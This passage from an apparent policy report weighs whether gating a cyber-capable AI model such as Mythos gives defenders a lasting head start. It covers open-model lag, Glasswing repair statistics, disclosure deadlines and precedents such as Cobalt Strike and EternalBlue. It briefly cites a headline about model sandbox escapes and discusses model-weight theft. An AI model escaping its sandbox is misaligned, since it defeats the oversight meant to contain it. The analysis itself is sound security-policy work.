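These dates are rough estimates that depend on Mythos Preview being a typical leading model. If it was unusually far ahead at hacking, open models will take longer to match it. An index also averages many tests, so a model can reach the same score and still fail at the task an attacker cares about. For example, AISI and its US counterpart assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write a complete exploit for a known flaw (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). A model could do well at this and still be poor at finding new flaws.

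On some tests, the gap between open and restricted models is already small. Vals, a company that tests AI models, had them attack simulated company networks in two scenarios. They had to get in through a public website in one scenario and break into one company to reach another in the second. An open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, and OpenAI's restricted Daybreak model completed 81%, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's less restricted models.

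A gap of eight percentage points can't be converted into a number of months. When two models can both do most of a test, their scores will be close even if one is much better at harder work. A harder test can produce a much wider gap, as AISI's hardened network did.

Some defenders also benefit when a head start ends. Vals's chief executive thinks the low price of open models gives security workers a strong reason to use them. A town's water company that never passed Anthropic's vetting can download DeepSeek on the same day criminals can.

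### Falling costs help the leaders too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a capability can spread while its original developer stays ahead. As chips become cheaper and researchers learn to train equally good models with less computing power, more organisations can afford to train a model that only one company could afford before. Pilz and his colleagues call this the "access effect". The same savings also let the leading company train a better model if it keeps spending as much as before, which they call the "performance effect".

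Suppose the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months, and the leading company always spends $1 billion. (These figures are invented.) A rival with $500 million can match the leader's current model in eight months, after one halving. A rival with $125 million needs three halvings, or two years. In general:

lag = halving time × log₂(leader's budget ÷ rival's budget)

By the end of those two years, the leader's $1 billion buys eight times as much training. The smaller rival therefore eventually matches each of the leader's models but stays two years behind. A rival can do better than this formula predicts if it saves money through distillation or has better researchers.

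The leading models kept improving in 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's November model was better at finding flaws than its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster than GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardened network. According to Help Net Security, AISI also saw models there form hypotheses about the network's defences, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done on AISI's earlier networks.

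A gatekeeper can therefore give defenders a new head start with each new model, even after the previous head start has run out. Defenders with the latest Mythos can look for flaws that attackers with open models won't be able to find until next year. But a new head start does little for a hospital whose software still contains a flaw that last April's model could find. It may also add to the backlog of repairs, because each new model produces another list of flaws before people have fixed the last one.

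### Fitting the repairs into the time available

To use a head start, defenders must find a flaw, confirm that it is real, repair it and get the repair onto people's computers. All of these steps have to happen before attackers can get an equivalent model:

time to install = head start − time to find and confirm − time to repair

Suppose the head start is 120 days and Anthropic takes 30 of them to find and confirm a flaw in a program that hospitals use. It then gives the program's maintainer 90 days to fix the flaw before publishing it. If the maintainer uses all 90 days, the fix comes out on day 120, just as attackers get a model that can find the same flaw, and hospitals have had no time to install the fix. If the maintainer had only 30 days and met that deadline, hospitals would have 60 days to install it.

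| Head start | Found and confirmed on | Time to repair | Time left to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | Day 30 | 90 days | 0 days |
| 120 days | Day 30 | 30 days | 60 days |
| 200 days | Day 30 | 90 days | 80 days |
| 200 days | Day 30 | 30 days | 140 days |
| 120 days | Day 100 | 30 days | None (10 days late) |

The last row matters because nobody finds all the flaws in the first month. When many findings are waiting to be checked, a flaw near the end of the queue can remain unfixed when the head start ends, however quickly the maintainer works. Hiring more people to check findings may then help more than a shorter deadline.

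A shorter deadline can also do harm. Suppose the maintainer is a volunteer who needs 80 days regardless of the deadline. Under the 90-day deadline, the flaw stays private until the repair comes out on day 110. Under the 30-day deadline, Anthropic publishes the flaw on day 60, and for the next 50 days anyone can read about the unrepaired flaw, so an attacker wouldn't need a strong AI model to find it. A shorter deadline is therefore worthwhile if it makes people repair software faster, or if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway.

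### What the scans of open-source software found

Anthropic uses Mythos and other Claude models to search open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, and publishes running totals. Its public dashboard (Anthropic (2026)) gave these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
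| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by the project | 629 |

The first number, 37,966, counts candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected flaws that Claude produced, before anybody checked them. Many news reports treat it as a count of flaws, but the true number of flaws could be close to 37,966 or much lower.

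Six outside firms do most of the checking. They reproduce each problem, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainer. By November they had reviewed about 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic says this human review is the bottleneck. Anthropic and the firms have not yet reported some confirmed flaws to the maintainers because they lack the capacity.

To speed things up, Anthropic has sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without the independent check, some of them at the maintainers' request. These make up 63% of all the reports in the table, and Anthropic warns that they may include false alarms.

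The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, which is impressive for an automated search. However, this rate includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic also tells the firms to prioritize the most serious findings, so the rest may be less reliable.

### How many of the flaws have maintainers repaired?

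Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed Project Glasswing since April. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 217 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, a list with one entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. That is 0.57% of the 37,966 candidates. (Infosecurity Magazine (2026) gave the share as "less than 0.5%", which is slightly too low.)

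Garrity's percentage looks so low partly because the denominator includes thousands of suspected flaws that nobody has checked. Maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. Of the 5,087 findings they did receive, they fixed 217, or about 4%.

Anthropic's own count of 629 repairs, about 12% of the reported findings, is almost three times Garrity's. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) pointed out the same mismatch in September's figures, with 421 repairs on Anthropic's dashboard and only 202 in its ledger. He wondered whether Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and not checked it enough.

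Delay could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and reveals what a finding was only after its disclosure period ends. But it normally waited 45 days after a repair before publishing full details, so most of the 421 repairs should have appeared in the ledger by 2 November.

The sources differ on the trend as well as the total. According to the ledger, maintainers repaired only 15 more flaws between September and November, and Garrity concluded that repairs had stalled. According to the dashboard, they repaired 208 more. The dashboard had counted only 97 repairs in late May. Anthropic's figures show slow but real progress, although they still leave seven out of eight reported findings without a known repair.

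Garrity also cited about 1,650 entries that Anthropic had marked as duplicates, almost all since September, as confirmation of his warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's findings waited. But in Anthropic's ledger, a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If others already knew about the bug, Anthropic marks the entry as withdrawn. There were 419 withdrawn entries, some of them withdrawn for unrelated reasons.

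Garrity's September article has better evidence that other people find the same flaws. He identified 18 flaws that projects had fixed before Anthropic told them, so the secrecy and the queue achieved nothing in those cases.

### What it is like to receive the reports

A maintainer who gets many reports at once has to decide which to handle first, and Claude's severity ratings are not a reliable guide. Garrity looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Maintainers may understate the seriousness of flaws in their own software, but they also know more about how people use it.

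Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program that much other software relies on. In his first experience with Mythos, it reported five findings, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans open-source projects and sends the results straight to the maintainers for them to check. Stenberg received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could count, he had confirmed six as low severity, not yet assessed nine, and rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, which was 76% of the 25 he had assessed. However, Infosecurity Magazine wrote that he had analysed all 34.

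This is compatible with the 94.2% rate from the outside firms, which reviewed different findings from many projects. Curl may also be harder than most projects to find serious flaws in. But the result suggests that human reviewers had been saving maintainers a lot of work. If each of the 45 reports takes two hours to check, Stenberg has to spend more than two working weeks on them for a handful of minor fixes. Anthropic tries to limit the burden by agreeing on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending a large batch.

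Anthropic has also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations through Glasswing, and in August it announced a fund of $35 million in Claude credits for groups that repair open-source software or automate repairs. Groups can use the credits to have a model write repairs, but not to pay volunteers to check them, and the shortage seems to be of people's time.

### Repairs that the public cannot see

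The dashboard and the ledger cover only open-source software. Most companies in Glasswing also have private code, which they can fix without telling anyone. If a bank finds a flaw in its own payment system, it can fix it that afternoon. Customers don't have to install anything, so the bank has little reason to request an entry in the public CVE list. Even open-source maintainers sometimes release a fix without publishing a notice.

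The ledger can leave out many repairs. Mozilla said in April that version 150 of its Firefox browser repaired 271 flaws that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. That is 54 more than were listed as repaired in the entire ledger by November.

The largest figure comes from organisations with early access, some of which reported a total of at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic网安模型首次进入美政府云，早期计划发现至少12.9万个漏洞* (2026). The organisations confirmed the flaws themselves, and no independent body audited the count. According to unwire.hk, Anthropic did not publish how serious the flaws were or how many had been repaired. The figure shows that the public totals leave out many discovered flaws, but it does not measure how much safer the organisations became.

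One analyst at Booz Allen, an American consulting firm in the programme, used Mythos Preview to examine eight working systems, spread over 138 collections of code, in 12 days. The firm estimated that this would normally have taken a larger team several months. If that is right, the first step in the worked example has become much shorter for organisations with access. People who know the systems still have to make the repairs, and Anthropic expects checking to become more of a bottleneck as the number of findings grows.

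The public totals also leave out Anthropic's 18,000 internal repairs. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Amodei as saying that this number was typical of what AI searches were finding across the industry. It also claims that other companies have found even more with Mythos, but doesn't name them.

Garrity's 217 is therefore a poor estimate of how many flaws defenders have repaired with Mythos, and the real number is probably many times higher. The public count can also overstate people's safety, because Anthropic counts a flaw as repaired once the project releases a new version, which it acknowledges may not be widely installed. A more useful measure would be the share of computers still running the vulnerable version when the head start ends. Large companies could report this for their own machines without revealing the flaws.

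### Have attackers exploited the flaws?

Garrity searched public records for flaws credited to Anthropic and found 442 entries in the CVE list, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published so far in 2026. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442. His wider figures, which he discussed in August on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), showed many more published flaws but no year-to-year growth in the number that attackers exploited.

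Garrity concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. His figures are evidence against the idea that a wave of attacks using AI-discovered flaws had already arrived. But a successful gate would also keep the number of attacks low, if defenders repaired the flaws before attackers learned about them. The low number could equally mean that criminals don't need new flaws because old ones and stolen passwords still work. It is hard to tell which explanation is right without knowing what attackers would have done if Mythos had been available to everyone.

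Attackers are also trying to automate this work. In November, Google's threat researchers reported finding an exposed server containing exploit_agent, a set of attack tools built to look for flaws and develop exploits for them.

In October, Anthropic conceded that Glasswing had not reduced the risk enough, and said that the people who defend critical infrastructure and open-source software faced severe shortages of resources. One reason is the scale of the problem. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, so by that estimate the original gate admitted no more than about one in a thousand of those who needed to prepare.

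### Anthropic shortens its deadlines

On 16 November, Anthropic announced that it would give maintainers less time to fix flaws before it publishes them. It had based its old rules on the assumptions that fixes would be written at human speed and that anyone else was unlikely to find the same flaw. It no longer believes either, because models now help write fixes and it is seeing others find the same flaws more often.

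Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) compares the old and new rules:

| | Reports sent before 1 January 2027 | Reports sent from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Deadline if attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |
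| Wait before asking an outside coordinator to contact a silent maintainer | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a repair and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

For a serious flaw, the longest normal wait for full details therefore falls from 135 days to 60. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension if the maintainer is making progress. In the worked example, if the maintainer used the extension, hospitals would have 46 days to install the repair instead of 60.

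Anthropic has left some reports of serious flaws unpublished past its old 90-day deadline, and it is now giving the maintainers another 30 days. Maintainers who couldn't fix a flaw in 90 days may not fix it in another 30, particularly if more reports arrive in the meantime. Anthropic says it will keep including a suggested fix where it can, which should help most with simple bugs.

Project Zero, Google's team that searches for software flaws, is also shortening its deadline, but more slowly. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it will cut the deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. The deadline will be the same for every flaw, because Project Zero thinks a flaw's seriousness doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. That is a fair objection to Anthropic's extra 15 days for minor flaws, but attackers have more reason to use a serious flaw once they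 find it, and maintainers with limited time need to know what to repair first.

The new deadlines exclude findings that no human has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, and Anthropic hasn't said what deadline applies to them. Anthropic will also agree on separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure. This is reasonable, because a power company can't shut down a plant for every bug. But some of the systems Glasswing was meant to protect may therefore take longer to fix than a head start of four to seven months allows.

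## What happened to earlier technologies restricted to approved buyers?

If restrictions fail because people copy the restricted item, they should have worked better on things that people cannot copy. Three of the cases below involve software or knowledge, which people can copy easily. The fourth involves cold tablets, which people making illegal drugs use up and have to buy again. Four cases cannot prove a rule, especially since failed restrictions tend to become better known than successful ones, but they show what people did after they were refused access.

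### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike, which went on sale in 2012, is a program for penetration testers who have already got into a network. The tester installs a small agent called Beacon on a computer there. Beacon connects to a server the tester controls and lets the tester explore the network, copy files and install more software, as a real attacker would. Its maker, Fortra, vets buyers and requires them to follow usage restrictions and export controls, according to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023).

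Approved buyers receive the program itself. Criminals got hold of older versions and "cracked" them, altering the software to run without a valid licence. The UK's National Crime Agency says criminals have downloaded pirated copies from illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s, so the vetting delayed them by a few years at most. The agency also says the training guides and videos made for paying customers helped criminals with little skill or money.

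Attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's public health service in 2021, and had taken over more than 80% of its IT system by the time they demanded a ransom. Microsoft estimated that hackers had used such copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years. It also linked ransomware associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Microsoft saw hackers working in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies too.

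The vetting presumably stopped some careless criminals from buying the program under their own names. It may also have kept the newest version from many others, since Microsoft describes the pirated copies as old, but criminals were still able to shut down a hospital with an old version.

Fortra later regained some control. On 31 March 2023, a US court allowed Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that shares security information among healthcare organisations, to disrupt the servers behind the cracked copies. They could not delete the copies from criminals' computers, but Beacon has to connect to a server, and the company hosting that server can switch it off. In June 2024, the National Crime Agency led a week of police action against 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 (86%) were offline.

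In early 2025, Fortra said that the number of unauthorised copies observed in use had fallen by 80% in two years. It had also helped to seize more than 200 web domains. The average time between finding a malicious server and taking it down was less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. That is much faster than before, but a criminal can still complete an attack that takes only three days before the server is taken down.

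The 80% is the maker's own figure. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks the servers criminals use to control infected computers, provides a rough outside check. The table combines figures from Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Q4 2023* and its updates for July to December 2025 and January to June 2026. It also includes Sliver, an open-source program that does a similar job and that anyone can download for free.

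| Newly observed servers | Cobalt Strike | Sliver | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 | 6,428 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 5,284 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 5,355 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 4,118 |

Spamhaus's count of new Cobalt Strike servers fell by only 27% between late 2023 and early 2025, much less than the 80% drop Fortra reported. Both figures could be right, because Fortra counted copies in use and its two-year period started earlier. A criminal who loses a server every week and replaces it adds to Spamhaus's count each time, so faster takedowns could even raise the count.

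By the first half of 2026, the fall since late 2023 had reached 80% on Spamhaus's count too. But Sliver's growth offset about half of it, so the two programs together fell by only 36%. Spamhaus does not know whether the latest drop happened because of the takedowns, because criminals changed their tactics, or both. Recorded Future, a company that tracks hacking groups, found in its *2025 Year in Review* that Cobalt Strike still accounted for about half of the attack-tool servers it detected in 2025, but that its share was shrinking as rivals such as Ligolo and Supershell grew.

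Enforcement therefore seems to have made Cobalt Strike much harder to misuse, but it made hacking overall harder by a smaller amount, because criminals switched to Sliver, which they didn't have to crack.

### EternalBlue

Access to EternalBlue, an attack program widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, was much more tightly restricted. The agency apparently kept it for its own hackers, and The Washington Post reported in 2017 that they had used it for more than five years. The program exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that let an attacker run code on another computer without its user clicking on anything.

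The secrecy probably kept the program from other governments and criminals during those years, but it also meant that Microsoft did not know about the flaw and could not repair it. Central Florida Public Media (2017) reported that the agency seemed to have told the company only after someone had stolen the program.

Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) says the company released a patch on 14 March 2017 for the flaw that EternalBlue exploits. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online, where anyone could download it. On 12 May, somebody released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked people's files and demanded payment. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea.

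Defenders had 59 days to install the repair before the WannaCry attack, and many did not. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the attack affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It disrupted at least 34% of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and other health services, and more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled, according to the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. All the affected health organisations had the same weaknesses, which they could have fixed with simple steps.

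A security researcher stopped most of the spread that evening by activating a "kill switch", a check inside WannaCry that made it shut down. The kill switch did not disable EternalBlue, and in June other attackers used the same exploit in NotPetya, which did great damage to companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. Nobody could take EternalBlue back, so the only lasting remedy was to patch the vulnerable computers. Microsoft even issued a patch for Windows XP, which it no longer supported.

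Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military, according to Fortune (2017). A stolen exploit is more dangerous than a stolen missile in one respect, because it can be copied for any number of attackers. It is less dangerous in another, because a software update can protect a computer against it.

EternalBlue is a closer precedent than Cobalt Strike for restricting access to an AI model's findings, because it was a single attack whose value depended on a repairable flaw. Its history is a strong argument for using the period of secrecy to fix software. The NSA restricted access to EternalBlue for years, far longer than the head starts of 2026, but defenders had a patch for only the last month of that time.

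### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, the US government classed most strong encryption as a munition, and a company needed a licence to export it. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to still be able to read foreign communications.

The limits worked by restricting the length of the key. A key is a string of ones and zeros, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. From 1992, companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys:

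possible keys = 2ⁿ, so 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion and 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try one after another. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, took eight days to find the 40-bit key protecting a test message from Netscape, then the leading web browser. He used idle time on about 120 workstations and two larger machines. Netscape sold Americans a version with 128-bit keys, which no one could have broken this way.

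For several years, the limits kept strong encryption from ordinary foreigners who used American software, and spies may have benefited. The limits did much less to stop anyone who was looking for it. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages to rebuild a later version legally.

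Foreign companies could develop their own encryption products without copying American ones, because the mathematics was public. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods. Spies and drug traffickers could buy these strong products, and American companies lost sales to their foreign competitors.

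Faster computers also made the permitted keys weaker. In 1996 the government began to allow 56-bit keys more widely, at first for companies that promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. Criminals would soon be able to break any key short enough for an intelligence agency to break, and businesses were beginning to take payments online.

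As these pressures combined, the US government loosened its export controls on encryption at the end of the decade. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a US National Research Council committee had already recommended relaxing the controls progressively but not eliminating them, which implies that it still saw some value in delay. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the limits on publishing encryption source code violated free speech, but it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In September the White House announced new rules, which took effect in January 2000 and let companies sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a technical review. The government kept its bans on sales to a few hostile countries, but it never regained control over the strength of ordinary people's encryption.

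The restriction went on causing harm after it ended because many servers kept the old export-strength settings so that old browsers could still connect. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), David Adrian and colleagues showed that an attacker could make modern browsers and servers use a deliberately weak setting from the 1990s. Of the million most popular websites, 8.4% were vulnerable. This risk is particular to restrictions that work by selling everyone else a weakened version of a product meant to protect people.

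### Cold medicine and methamphetamine

Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine are common ingredients of cold and asthma medicines, but people can also chemically convert them into the illegal stimulant methamphetamine. Methamphetamine makers cannot copy the tablets, so restricting who can buy them controls a supply they need for every batch.

In May 1995, the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers that may have been providing more than half of the precursors used nationwide to make methamphetamine. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia measured the results in *The War on Drugs* (2009). The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by about half, and admissions for treatment fell by 35%.

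Few software restrictions have had as large and well-measured an effect as this restriction on drug ingredients, but the effect didn't last. The drug's price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months, because drug makers had found other sources of ingredients, including tablets the rules covered less strictly. Dobkin and Nicosia also found no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially, even while the drug was scarce.

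States tried again from 2004, this time by restricting ordinary shoppers, and a federal law followed in 2006. Pharmacies had to keep the medicines behind the counter, check each buyer's ID, record the sale and limit how much one person could buy. These rules are a close physical equivalent of a verification programme, and they had the same weakness. An illegal drug maker could pay a group of people to each buy the permitted amount, a practice called "smurfing".

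The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tracked the results in *Drug Control* (2013). Police and other agencies recorded almost 24,000 methamphetamine laboratory incidents in 2004, including finds of dumped chemicals and equipment as well as working laboratories. The number fell to about 7,000 by 2007, then rose to about 15,000 in 2010 as smurfing spread and people adopted a simpler method that needed only small amounts of medicine.

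Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg estimated in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2014) that state restrictions reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, but they found no evidence that people used less of the drug. The laboratories that closed were mostly small, and large producers in Mexico supplied much of the market. The closures still benefited people living nearby, since home laboratories cause fires and leave poisonous waste in houses where children live.

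Mexico then restricted pseudoephedrine too, and banned most uses of it in 2008. Large producers there switched to a method that uses different starting chemicals. In its *2020 National Drug Threat Assessment*, the DEA reported that most methamphetamine in the United States came from Mexico and was pure, potent and cheap. Restricting the medicine had helped to move production to bigger, more skilled organisations that no longer needed pseudoephedrine.

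Governments could keep tightening restrictions, however, and each attempt had some effect on home production of methamphetamine. Oregon began requiring a doctor's prescription for pseudoephedrine in 2006, and its laboratory incidents fell by more than 90% from their 2004 peak, though much of that fall came before the prescription rule. A state can still restrict tablets that pharmacies haven't yet sold, but the National Security Agency had no equivalent way to restrict EternalBlue once it was online.

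The restriction also harmed honest customers. To keep cold remedies on open shelves, many manufacturers replaced pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine. In 2023, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration concluded unanimously that phenylephrine does not work as a decongestant when swallowed. Millions of people with colds had therefore been buying a substitute that did not relieve their congestion, and probably few of them knew.

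### Does copying decide whether a gate works?

Copying explains only part of these results:

| | What the gate delayed | What people used instead | Control recovered later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | Criminal use, by a few years at most | Cracked copies, then free tools such as Sliver | Considerable over the program, less over hacking |
| EternalBlue | Use by others, for about five years | The leaked program itself | None over the program; repairs reduced its value |
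| Encryption | Strong encryption in American products sold abroad, for most of the 1990s | PGP and foreign products | Almost none |
| Cold medicines | Much of the drug supply for a few months in 1995; home laboratories for longer | Other suppliers, smurfing, then Mexican producers using other chemicals | Repeatedly over home laboratories, little over the drug supply |

Ease of copying was not the only thing that determined how well restrictions worked. Medicines were the hardest to copy, and restricting them produced the sharpest drop in harm, but drug makers got around the restrictions within months in 1995. EternalBlue could be copied perfectly, yet it stayed secret for years because very few people had it and they worked for an agency that is good at keeping secrets. Good substitutes defeated the other restrictions at least as much as copies did.

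Whether a technology can be copied matters more after restrictions on buyers have failed. A government that loses control of tablets can still restrict the next shipment, but nobody can restrict further use of a file that is already on an attacker's disk. Cobalt Strike is a partial exception because its users also need servers, which hosting companies can take away. Enforcement can therefore recover some control over a copied tool if its users still depend on something others supply.

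This suggests that a stolen AI model would be harder to control than pseudoephedrine but perhaps easier to control than EternalBlue. A cracked copy of Cobalt Strike runs on an ordinary laptop, whereas the largest models need expensive chips. A thief who rents those chips depends on a cloud company, which could cut him off if it learned what he was running. But if he buys the chips, he can use them for years, whereas someone making methamphetamine needs more tablets every month, so restricting chip sales gives less control than restricting tablet sales. Control also becomes harder as developers fit more ability into models small enough to run at home.

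AI companies such as Anthropic have another advantage over Fortra because their customers never receive the model, so a dishonest customer has no file to pass on. Fortra gave its buyers the program itself, and one dishonest or careless buyer was enough to start the piracy. The piracy of Cobalt Strike is therefore a better guide to what happens to open-weight models, or to a model like LLaMA that its developer sends to approved researchers. It is little help in predicting how often thieves will succeed in stealing weights from a company's own servers.

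The speed of AI progress also makes these precedents hard to apply. Criminals could use old copies of Cobalt Strike for years because the program did much the same job in each version. An old AI model keeps its abilities too, but rivals soon offer better models, so thieves have less reason to steal it and governments have less time to organise a response. Fortra's campaign took two years to produce the fall it reported. By the estimates for open-weight models, an AI developer might have four to seven months before people could download an equivalent model and no longer needed the stolen copy.

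Encryption is the closest precedent for a fixed limit becoming outdated. The US government limited key length, but computing power became cheaper and foreign companies built their own products. Within a few years, the limit mainly affected American companies and their customers. An AI restriction set at a fixed level of ability could become outdated in the same way. But encryption needed only published mathematics and a good programmer, while few groups can train a leading AI model, so an AI restriction is more likely to delay someone than the encryption limits were.

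## What other protections does a gate need?

Once EternalBlue was online, the patch protected a computer no matter who was attacking it. Similar protections work against a copied AI model. If the extortionist from the earlier examples runs a stolen copy of Mythos at home, none of Anthropic's controls apply to him. But he still has to break into a hospital, collect a ransom and avoid arrest, and other people can stop him at each step without knowing which model he used.

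### Protections that still work after copying

An exploit fails if the hospital has installed the repair for the flaw it targets, whether Mythos, an open-weight model or a person wrote the exploit. But repairs protect only against flaws that somebody has found and fixed, and by November maintainers had repaired only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

Fraud controls work against attacks that deceive people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) give the example of a phisher who asks a model to collect public information about a company's employee and write a persuasive email. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the model cannot distinguish an email meant for marketing from one meant for theft. The company's mail filter can check incoming messages for suspicious patterns. If the email gets through, the employee's browser may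 still block the fake login page it links to. Companies developed these defences against human fraudsters, so the defences don't depend on an AI developer's cooperation.

Someone who wants to build a virus needs physical materials as well as advice. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying. These checks can work even if every safeguard on an AI model has failed, because the model can't supply the DNA.

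The main weakness of DNA screening is that some sellers may not do it. American sellers had no legal duty to screen orders as of January 2026, according to a briefing from Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026). A 2024 federal framework did not cover work without federal funding, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to make sellers screen orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). The Office of Senator Tom Cotton lists several sellers among the bill's supporters, including Twist Bioscience. Sellers that already screen may want the law partly because it would impose the same costs on their competitors.

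The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, describes screening as a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader system. Screening calls for caution partly because it works best when an order resembles a known danger. The opinion article *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, in The Scientist, warns that AI could help people disguise dangerous orders, so the screening technology has to improve too.

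The victim of a successful attack can still limit the damage. A hospital can disconnect infected computers, cancel stolen passwords and restore its records from backups that the attacker couldn't reach. If it can do this within a day, it has much less reason to pay a ransom, although the attacker may still threaten to publish patients' records.

Police can arrest an attacker whichever AI model he used, but an arrest usually comes after the harm, and some governments shelter criminals who attack foreigners. The threat of prison also does little to deter someone who expects to die in his own attack.

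### What a copy does to layers of protection

Security specialists call a combination of protections "defence in depth". If an attack gets through one layer, another may stop it. Suppose a gate, the developer's classifiers and the hospital's own defences each stop 80% of the attacks that reach them:

share that gets through = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Of 1,000 attacks, 8 succeed. If the attackers have a copy of the model, they bypass the gate and the classifiers, and only the hospital's defences remain. Then 20% of the attacks succeed, which is 200 in 1,000, or 25 times as many.

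The result depends on who controls the layers. The table assumes that a copy bypasses every layer on the developer's side and none of the others:

| Layers the developer controls | Layers elsewhere | Gets through without a copy | Gets through with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.8% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8% | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.8% | 4% |
| 0 | 3 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

As long as nobody copies the model, all four arrangements seem equally safe. A low number of successful attacks is therefore poor evidence that society is ready for someone to copy it.

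### Why real layers are rarely independent

The figure of 0.8% assumes that the layers are independent, meaning that an attacker who gets past one is no more likely than anyone else to get past the next. This is rarely true, because attackers differ in skill. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 attackers are amateurs, whom each layer stops 90% of the time, and 200 are professionals, whom each layer stops 40% of the time:

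| Attackers remaining | Amateurs | Professionals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
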